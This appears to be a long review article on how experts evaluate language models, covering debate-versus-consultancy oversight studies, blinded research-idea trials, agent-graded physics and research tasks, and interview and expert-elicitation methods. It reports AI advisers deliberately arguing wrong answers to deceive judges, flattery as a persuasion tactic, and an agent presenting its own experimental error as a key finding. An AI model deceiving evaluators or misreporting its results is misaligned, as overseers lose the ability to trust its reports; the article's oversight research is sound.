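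*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team and the researchers themselves, took turns as judges and advisers. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges decided when to stop, and sessions averaged about 1,000 words.

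Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were shorter. An adviser who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. An opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to present the key evidence, but in about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get it from a dishonest adviser.

These percentages show how strongly a judge's acceptance supports an answer. If judges in consultancy accepted 40% of wrong answers and were right 74% of the time overall, they must have accepted about 88% of right ones, so their acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.2. In debate, judges chose the right side 84% of the time and the wrong side 16%, so their acceptance multiplied the odds by about 5.

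The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also kept reusing the same quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories with GPT-4 Turbo, a later model that argued better, as the adviser, and selected its most persuasive arguments from 16 attempts. Their 21 paid human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Each transcript was limited to 900 words. When a language model was the judge, more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, apparently because nobody rebutted them.

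Khan and colleagues also let some of the human judges question the debaters, but this did not make the judges more accurate. The result is a little like Rathi and colleagues' finding that people who read a conversation judged almost as well as those who took part in it. The judges in both studies were not experts, so a specialist's questions might have helped more. The human debates also depended on verified quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

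Newer studies have used questions about the real world, on which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 lay people judge factual claims after questioning one or two AI advisers for about 11 minutes. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 lay people on little-known developments in science and technology.

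| Study | Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

The results in the last two rows are less clear than they look. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate had a large advantage among people with mainstream views (71% against 56%), but the difference among sceptics (69% against 64%) could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have gained partly because it happened to start low. With fewer than a hundred judges in each group,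 the final difference of nine points could also be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered, to see whether what they had learned from the debate would carry over. Those judges were right 58% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debate seems to help human judges when the debaters are skilled and can point to evidence the judge can trust, but the benefit is neither large nor certain.

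### Why a private conversation resembles consultancy

An expert who interviews a model hears from only one source. If the model omits a study that contradicts its answer, no other source in the conversation will supply it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person's exchange with a single model as a consultancy.

The resemblance is closest when the model agrees with a mistake the expert already holds. When judges in Rahman and colleagues' study began with the wrong answer and met a consultant who argued for it, they still had the wrong answer at the end of 81% of sessions. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they abandoned it about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence twice as much as debate did.

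Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which usually tries to be right, a consultant is told to defend a wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a study in which language models did the judging, says this probably makes consultancy too easy to beat. Michael and colleagues' figures for human consultants support this. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and judges had behaved as before, the judges' accuracy would have been about 85%, as good as debate, but they could have reached 90% by always believing the consultant.

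That objection is strong for someone who only wants answers, but an evaluator wants to know whether the adviser is reliable, and a judge who believes everything cannot find out. The evaluator needs to know how often the judge accepts a wrong answer. That rate was 40% in consultancy, and it does not depend on how rare wrong answers are. It might be lower for a chatbot that is not trying to deceive anyone, though an honest mistake can also be harder to detect than a lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes the forced lying from its version of consultancy, but its judges are also language models.

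The judges in all the human studies were also chosen because they lacked relevant knowledge. A chemist who talks with a model about chemistry can reject many false claims unaided, which Michael and colleagues' judges could not do. That advantage shrinks as the conversation moves towards questions the chemist cannot answer, which are often the ones that make a model seem most impressive.

People do not seem to learn from conversation alone that an adviser is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had lay participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the good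 assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most closely associated with success.

A specialist gets a little feedback by catching some errors during the conversation. To find the rest, the specialist has to check the model's answers outside the conversation, as Schwartz did when he recalculated Claude's results.

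## Expert verdicts compared with later results

An expert who praises a model's research idea is in effect predicting that the idea will work, and one who marks its calculation wrong is predicting that a careful recalculation would give a different answer. Researchers can test these predictions by running the experiment or redoing the calculation. Few have done so, but those who did found that experts had both overrated and underrated models' work.

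### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The reviewers who missed the copied "resonance graph" took part in a large blind comparison. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one research proposal each within ten days. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics. It wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them to find the best. Then 79 researchers in the field, including 24 of the proposal writers, scored the proposals from 1 to 10. They spent about half an hour on each review and did not talk with a model.

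The blinding was unusually careful. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to pick out the AI proposals were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

The reviewers gave the AI proposals an average novelty score of 5.64 and the human proposals 4.84. That gap is a little under half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen AI proposal's novelty score would be higher than a randomly chosen human proposal's roughly 62% of the time. The average overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI proposals and 4.68 for the human ones.

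There were good reasons to treat these scores cautiously even then. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves picked the same best and worst proposals. They agreed only 56% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, agreed 66% of the time on the same measure. Overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting a proposal seemed (0.85) and barely with how feasible it seemed (0.10). The human proposals were also not the writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

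Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned proposal without knowing who had written it. People had written 19 of the proposals and the model had written 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and spent 103 hours on average before writing a short paper. Another 58 experts, also blind to authorship, reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviewers for each project.

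| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas after execution | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about two points overall and the human ideas about 0.6. The AI ideas' scores fell by significantly more on all four measures. The evidence that the human ideas ended up ahead is much weaker. Their lead is statistically significant on most measures if every review is treated as independent, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals relative to the human ones, but it does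 not settle whether the AI ideas were actually worse.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. At the proposal stage, many assumed the experiments would succeed and asked how interesting a success would be. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method did no better than a simpler one, cost too much to run, or had never been compared with a strong alternative. Some AI proposals had also included things nobody could afford, such as large panels of native speakers. The researchers replaced those panels with automatic scoring in six projects, but excluding those projects did not change the result.

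Luck may explain part of the two-point fall, but at most about half a point. When reviewers agree as little as these did, an unusually high score is partly luck and tends to drop when the work is graded again. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had averaged 5.38 overall as proposals, compared with 4.83 for the AI's 49 top-ranked proposals.

The drop in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment cannot make a method less original. The second set of reviewers spent longer on each project (53 minutes against 32) and may have recognised more earlier work, such as the kind Gupta and Pruthi's specialists found when they searched for plagiarism. Or the reviewers may have lowered all their other scores because the results were disappointing. If so, the later scores, like the earlier ones, partly reflect a general impression, and they are better evidence mainly because the reviewers had more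 information.

A scientist who hears an exciting suggestion from a chatbot is in the same position as the first reviewers. In these projects, early scores mostly predicted later ones only weakly, and AI ideas that were rated more exciting at the start tended to be rated somewhat less exciting at the end. However, the model is old, and the proposals were all about ways of prompting language models. Such proposals may be easier to make sound clever than, for example, a plan for a chemical synthesis.

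### When the answer key was wrong

Experts can also reject work that is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions, so the method was public but the answer was not. Solving such a problem means adapting a known idea to a new case, which is close to what understanding requires.

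The solvers were AI agents, models that can search the web and run programs, and they worked without human hints. The test compared their final numbers with the specialists'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, but its score first seemed lower because several of its answers did not match the key. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors. In every case where they corrected an error, Astra's answer was right. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many such cases there were.

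The scoring hardly needed blinding, because the answers were numbers, with no writing style to influence the scorer. Blinding mattered more for the second look, which began with a known disagreement between Astra and a specialist. Nobody would have had the same reason to recheck a matching answer, so the key could still contain mistakes that a specialist and an agent shared.

How an expert should react to a disagreement with a model depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose a specialist is wrong on 6% of a set of problems and a model on 2%, independently of each other. In 1,000 problems, only the specialist will be wrong on about 59 and only the model on about 19, so when exactly one of them is right, it will be the model about three-quarters of the time. If the model is instead wrong on 30%, only the specialist will be wrong on 42 problems and only the model on 282, so the specialist will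 be right in 87% of such disagreements. Experts who learned from older models to treat every disagreement as the model's mistake had a sound habit, but it stops being sound as models improve, and they can't tell from the conversation when that happens.

The weaker agents made more familiar errors. One problem required a calculation about black holes in four dimensions, but the relevant paper had done it in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The wrong final number revealed their mistake immediately, whereas Schwartz had needed hours of checking to confirm a similar mistake by Claude.

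Chandra and colleagues do not conclude that agents can do physics research by themselves. A physicist must first find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation, and in their experience agents have poor taste in problems and seldom switch to a better one when stuck. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify these weaknesses. Still, two physicists could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one asked it for calculations and the other for research directions, and both could be right about what they had seen.

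### Research and office work graded by hand

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more open-ended work. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data that a certain kind of model receives. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6 and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

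These graders had spent months on the questions they were judging. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, saw that the agent had tried a handful of signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. He called this inference "a huge leap". David Africa described the experiments in the first paper as "bizarre".

The graders were not blinded. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study, any of which could have lowered the marks. Kirgis and colleagues did not rely on blind conference reviewers because reruns of the review process at NeurIPS suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected a second time. Other evidence also supports the graders' low marks. Both papers broke the conference's page limit. The agents' own review step, which saw only the finished document,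 never recommended acceptance, and a different model given the second question failed in much the same ways. Bias might have lowered a mark from 3 to 2, but it seems unlikely that the papers were actually good.

The agents' literature reviews impressed both graders, and their first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The agents then dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. A specialist who talked with either agent on the first day would have heard a sensible plan from something that seemed to know the field. The failure appeared only when an agent had to decide what to do about bad results.

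Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI professionally to predict how it would go. Of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents ran hundreds of experiments and got past nearly every obstacle. The collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering ability, although most were right to expect the research to fall short.

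Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has graded models on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. Their summary does not mention blinding, and even a blinded grader who knows the house style might recognise a colleague's chart.

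In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have missed the error, because the result was surprising but clearly explained. In a separate Epoch test, agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and they warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

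In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

People who grade by hand may well see a difference that benchmarks miss, since the tasks involve judgement and context that a fixed answer key leaves out. But a gap of 17 points need not mean much on a small set of tasks. If one model completely failed two of October's 11 tasks and its rival got full marks on them, those two tasks alone would create an 18-point gap. A second team could grade the same outputs blind to show how much of the gap came from the graders, and a new set of tasks could show how much came from the choice of tasks.

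### What a machine-checked proof settles

A mathematical proof can be checked without graders if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can test every step against the rules of logic. When an interviewer asked Bubeck what would be an unambiguous demonstration, he named a proof of an unproved theorem, and such proofs now exist. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

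If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true, given the usual axioms. Fluent wording cannot get a false step past the checker, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how much the reader likes them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, if someone formalises a claim about all numbers of a certain kind but accidentally defines the kind so that no number belongs to it, the checker will accept a proof even though the claim applies to no numbers.

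A new proof is strong evidence that the model understands the mathematics, though it does not settle the question. The model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Sometimes the person prompting it is also unlikely to have led it to the proof. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training and could hardly have supplied the key idea.

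The proof doesn't show how often the model is right. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. In 10,000 independent attempts, at least one success is almost certain (99.995%), and the checker will pick it out from the failures. The proof therefore shows what the whole system can achieve, including the search and the checking. A mathematician who asks the same model a question in a chat window is judging a single attempt that no checker has verified. The checker also doesn't test the ordinary English explanation that comes with a proof, so that explanation can be wrong even when every formal line is right.

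Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, which can check every step of a formal proof. An oncologist can compare a model's diagnosis with a biopsy, but no program can check whether the model's explanation of the disease is sound.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can work with a model for weeks and still misjudge how much it helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

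The programmers knew when they were using AI, and they were judging its effect on their own work rather than whether it understood the code. But they still got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they were experts who had worked on those projects for about five years on average and could see immediately whether each program ran.

METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, suggests that the slowdown is out of date. About ten of the original programmers, working with later tools, took about 18% less time with AI, and a larger group of new recruits took about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The programmers' impressions in 2025 were still wrong, because they were confident that AI had sped them up when, on those tasks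 and with those tools, it had not. A general belief that AI saves time would have become more accurate later even if programmers had become no better at noticing its effect.

### Whether talking with models builds good intuition

Experts' quick judgements are sometimes excellent. Two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question of when to trust them. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident experts, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions without being able to say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for good quick judgement. The expert's surroundings must contain cues that are reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

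Nurses caring for premature babies can meet both conditions, since infections produce early signs and the nurse soon learns whether the baby was ill. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events mostly don't meet the first. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped choose candidates for officer training by watching them tackle a group exercise. He and his colleagues felt they could tell who would lead well. Reports from the officer school showed that their predictions were almost worthless, yet they felt just as confident about the next group of candidates.

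Conversation with a language model meets the first condition poorly. Fluent prose and correct use of technical terms are much weaker signs of knowledge in a model than in a person, especially if the model was trained on people's approval. The cues also change as new versions replace old ones every few months. Someone who learned in 2023 to spot weak answers by their invented references had a useful cue until chatbots that search the web began to cite real pages.

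Feedback is just as uneven. An expert who asks a model for a calculation and then redoes it learns within the hour whether the model was right, but one who concludes that a model "really understands" superconductivity may never find out whether that verdict was correct. The reviewers in the first study by Si and colleagues only scored proposals, and testing their scores required a second study that took its participants more than 4,000 hours. Feedback seems to help when people get it, as it helped lay participants in the study by Jones and colleagues resist a bad assistant.

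The programmers in METR's trial show that people need feedback on the specific judgement they are making. They learned within minutes whether a piece of code worked, and presumably became good at judging that. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they had no feedback on whether AI made them faster. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at some judgements but not at others that feel no different to them. Similarly, a chemist who often checks a model's reaction steps may learn to tell reliably when a step is wrong, but nothing has ever corrected the chemist's sense of how well the model understands chemistry.

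## How to run an expert evaluation that can be trusted

Employers also judge strangers by talking with them, and can later compare their judgments with how well the people they hire do the job. Psychologists have spent decades studying how well interviews predict job performance, but interviews with language models have no such track record.

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems worth asking, much as experts do when they talk with a model. In a structured one, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation with job performance of .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in performance that each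 accounts for, about 18% for structured interviews and 4% for unstructured ones.

Structured interviews also vary a lot, and roughly one in ten has a correlation below .18. Huffcutt and Murphy write in *Structured interviews* that employers use about six of some 18 possible ways to add structure, and that the six differ between employers. They also warn that good talkers sway interviewers even when the scoring scale is carefully designed, so a lively accountant may score higher than a more capable one who seems distant.

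Not everyone accepts that structure helps this much. Employers have performance records only for the people they hired, who differ from one another less than the applicants did, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this, but the result depends heavily on the method. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) applied a larger correction to an older collection of studies, allowed for probable unpublished studies, and arrived at .45 for structured interviews and .56 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues argue that such corrections are often far too large, because about 80% of studies tested current employees, among whom the problem is usually small. Their argument is a good answer to the .56 figure, but it doesn't address the unpublished studies. Allowing for those alone lowered the uncorrected average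 for structured interviews from .27 to .20, almost the same as the .19 for unstructured ones.

Oh and colleagues also cite a finding that the average of three or four unstructured interviews predicts about as well as one structured interview. Structure may therefore work mainly by making interviewers more consistent. If so, averaging the judgments of several experts who each talk freely with a model might provide some of the same benefit.

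Free interviews can also give interviewers unwarranted confidence. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had 76 students interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grades for a term. In one version, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random, saying yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. None of these interviews broke down, and the interviewers found them about as informative as other interviewers found truthful ones.

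The interviewers' predictions had a correlation of .31 with the actual grades. When they predicted the grades of someone they had not interviewed, using only background information such as earlier grades, the correlation was .61. The interview seems to have distracted them from better evidence. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead, and this made their predictions neither better nor worse. The evidence that interviews harm predictions is therefore weaker than the evidence that they create false confidence. The students were then told that half the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 who had watched one of those, 19 still thought it was genuine.

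These judges were students predicting grades, not specialists assessing understanding, but Dana and colleagues also describe a case involving professionals. In 1979 a medical school in Houston had to admit 50 applicants it had rejected largely because of interviews, and they did as well as the applicants it had originally accepted. A language model's answers are much easier to make sense of than random yeses and noes, so an expert's feeling of having learned a lot about a model is weak evidence that they have.

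### From free conversation to a written test

Free conversation is still a very good way to find out what to test. Suppose a kidney specialist talks with a model for an afternoon and notices that it handles drug doses well but never asks how old the patient is. She can then test whether it overlooks age by writing ten new cases in which the patient's age changes the right dose. Her judgment from the afternoon should not count towards the result, because she would be testing the hypothesis partly on the conversation that suggested it. The steps below are for the formal evaluation that follows.

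Before the evaluation begins, the organisers and experts write down what would count as failure. They might decide that the model fails if it recommends a dangerous dose in any of 20 cases, or accepts more than three of ten false premises. Without such a rule, a judge who has come to like the model can explain away its bad answers, as the psychiatrists did with PARRY's. The rules also need examples, because even a simple question can be unclear. Elangovan and colleagues note that "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves annotators unsure whether to count a wolf, or a dog that is half out of the picture. They recommend having people look for unclear cases first and adding some to the instructions. Concrete descriptions of each score clearly improved agreement among Sun and colleagues' annotators, which is evidence that this step makes judges more reliable. The claim that it also makes them more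 accurate rests only on argument.

Experts may need help writing evaluation criteria. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI, and repetitive tasks tired them. Degachi, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Domain Expert Evaluation Framework for Conversational Search in Healthcare*, asked eleven Dutch health professionals how they would judge a chatbot and drew seven criteria from their answers, including accuracy, empathy and fluency. But the professionals also suspected that information was unreliable if the wording seemed "robotic", so an expert's view of a chatbot's fluency may affect their rating of its accuracy, even when the two are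 separate criteria.

The experts should be specialists in the narrow field, not just in the broad discipline. This step has better support than most of the others because of Collins's second game. But specialists can share a mistaken belief, so a panel should include people from rival camps if the field has them.

Each expert also needs something to compare the model with. A weaker model shows whether the expert's praise depends on more than smooth prose, a human specialist shows what a good score looks like, and a version of the model instructed to flatter shows how much flattery raises the expert's rating. These comparisons act as controls, which the Doctor Fox lecture lacked. Nobody seems to have tested whether they make experts' judgments of a model more accurate.

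Organisers can plant questions with known answers to find the errors that experts miss. If a model answers ten of these questions wrongly and the expert accepts six of those answers, the organisers have a rough estimate of how often that expert approves a wrong answer. A free conversation gives no such estimate. Qazi and colleagues gave physicians faulty advice in a trial, which showed that planted errors can expose this weakness. Some questions should have false premises, mixed with sensible ones. Two specialists should solve each question independently, since TheoPhysEval found errors in solutions its own physicists had written. The questioner should not see the answer key, because they might unintentionally hint at the answers. Pfungst kept the answers from people who questioned Hans for the same reason.

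### Weighting experts by what they get right

Organisers can use known answers to score the experts as well as the model. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to score experts like this in subjects such as nuclear safety, where decisions depend on quantities that nobody can look up. Their method, called the classical model, is a form of expert elicitation, which means obtaining judgements from experts by a fixed procedure. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains the method.

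The experts answer target questions, which are the ones the organisers care about, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The truth should fall outside this range about once in ten questions. If an expert's ranges are honest and accurate, the chance of three or more misses in ten is 7%, the chance of four or more is 1%, and the chance of five or more is 0.2%.

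That probability serves, roughly, as the expert's accuracy score. The full version also considers how often the truth falls on each side of the middle value. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since "between 3% and 90%" is seldom much use. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, and an expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all. In this made-up example the cutoff is .05:

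| Expert | Misses in ten | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | .26 | 1.0 | .26 | 71% |
| B | 3 | .07 | 1.5 | .11 | 29% |
| C | 5 | .002 | 3.0 | below .01 | 0 |

Suppose the target question is how many of 100 new cases a model would solve. Expert A's range implies a 30% chance that it would solve at least 80, B's implies 50% and C's implies 95%. A simple average gives 58%, while the weighted average gives 36%. C gave the narrowest ranges and was wrong far too often, so the weighting keeps C's overconfidence from raising the panel's estimate.

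To use the method on language models, organisers have to replace "does it understand?" with quantities like this one. For the seed questions, experts could read an older model's transcripts and estimate how many of 50 cases it solved, which the organisers would already know. That would test nearly the same judgement the experts must make about the new model.

The classical model has a respectable record. Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighted combinations of the experts' judgments were more accurate and more informative overall than simple averages. One possible objection is that the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses attempts to answer this by splitting the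 seed questions into two groups. One later check set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting beat simple averaging in 26 of the 33 studies.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, are more cautious. They point out that the method assumes experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, but skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which the experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. They add that simple averages often do as well as weighted ones when the organisers want only a best estimate, and that weighting helps more when they need to know how uncertain that estimate is.

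Luck also matters, since even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more of ten questions. In the example, one expert ended up with 71% of the weight, which loses much of the benefit of a panel. The method also can't correct a bias that every expert shares. None of this evidence concerns verdicts on language models, so a small panel might reasonably publish the simple average next to the weighted one.

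### Running the conversations

In some conversations, the expert should reveal neither credentials nor opinions. For example, asking "What explains this result?" reveals less than asking "Isn't this obviously a measurement error?" Researchers have not shown how much such cues change specialists' verdicts. Many experts will mention their background in ordinary use, so it makes sense to run some conversations each way and compare them.

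The questioner should not know which model or person is answering. A short delay before each reply can hide how fast a model writes. The graders, who see the transcripts later, can read versions rewritten in one style, with the spelling corrected and the headings removed. Si and colleagues treated research proposals in much the same way. Elangovan and colleagues also advise changing the labels from one task to the next, so that a good early impression of "model A" doesn't affect its later grades. They recommend splitting answers into single facts for checking, so that graders don't miss a false sentence because the paragraph around it is polished.

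Rewriting an answer may remove a warning or correct a mistake, so someone has to check each rewritten answer against the original. A small test by Si and colleagues gives some evidence that rewriting hides who wrote an answer, but whether it makes experts' verdicts more accurate is still unsettled.

The person who grades a conversation should not be the one who held it. A separate grader has not been praised by the model and has no need to justify the time spent talking to it. But the evidence that this makes judges more accurate is weak. The students who only watched random interviews were nearly as easy to mislead as those who conducted them, and in Rathi and colleagues' experiment, readers were no better than questioners at recognising a machine. The practical benefit may be that several people can grade the same conversation.

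The organisers should publish every transcript, including the dull ones and the ones that an expert abandoned. Readers can then see whether the expert supplied part of an answer, and the organisers can't present only the exchanges that support their conclusion. Nobody has measured how many mistakes publication would catch. Later models may train on the published transcripts, including the planted questions, so the next evaluation will need new ones.

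### Private verdicts before discussion

Experts who discuss a model before recording their own verdicts may follow the most senior or most talkative person. The IDEA protocol, which researchers have used mainly in ecology, deals with this by fixing the order of the four steps it is named for: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

Each expert first studies the evidence and privately estimates the answer, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. A facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ but doesn't have to reach agreement. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers average these second estimates.

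Discussion can help when experts have understood a question differently. Suppose four experts estimate how many of 100 cases a model would solve, and their best guesses are 80, 78, 75 and 40. In discussion, they may find that the fourth expert counted a case as solved only if the model also chose the right treatment. Averaging the four guesses would then mix answers to two different questions. Once the group has agreed on a definition, the fourth expert might move to 72, or the other three might lower their estimates.

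Discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Hanea and Nane list dominant personalities and halo effects among the dangers of bringing experts together. If only one expert noticed a serious error and the others talk her out of it, the second estimates will be closer together and less accurate. The organisers should therefore publish the estimates from both rounds. Collecting the first verdicts privately certainly keeps the first round independent, but whether discussion then improves judgements of a language model still needs to be tested.

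Evaluators can also combine the two methods by adding seed questions to those that experts answer privately in IDEA, then using Cooke's scores to weight each expert's second estimate.

### When there is no answer key

For some questions, evaluators have no known answers to plant. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a document about the models' abilities and risks published in spring 2025, includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, meaning interests that matter morally. Eleos interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its own states. This was harder than a chemist asking about chemistry, because the interviewers could not look up whether the model really had a preference or an experience.

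An expert who judges a model's understanding could state what the method can't establish as prominently as the verdict. Eleos did this in its work on model self-reports, titling its account "Why Model Self-Reports Are Insufficient — and Why We Studied Them Anyway" (cited in Parker and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026, *Not a Self-Report*). When NYU (2025) announced a discussion of the work, it noted that both Anthropic and Eleos had warned against taking the evidence at face value.

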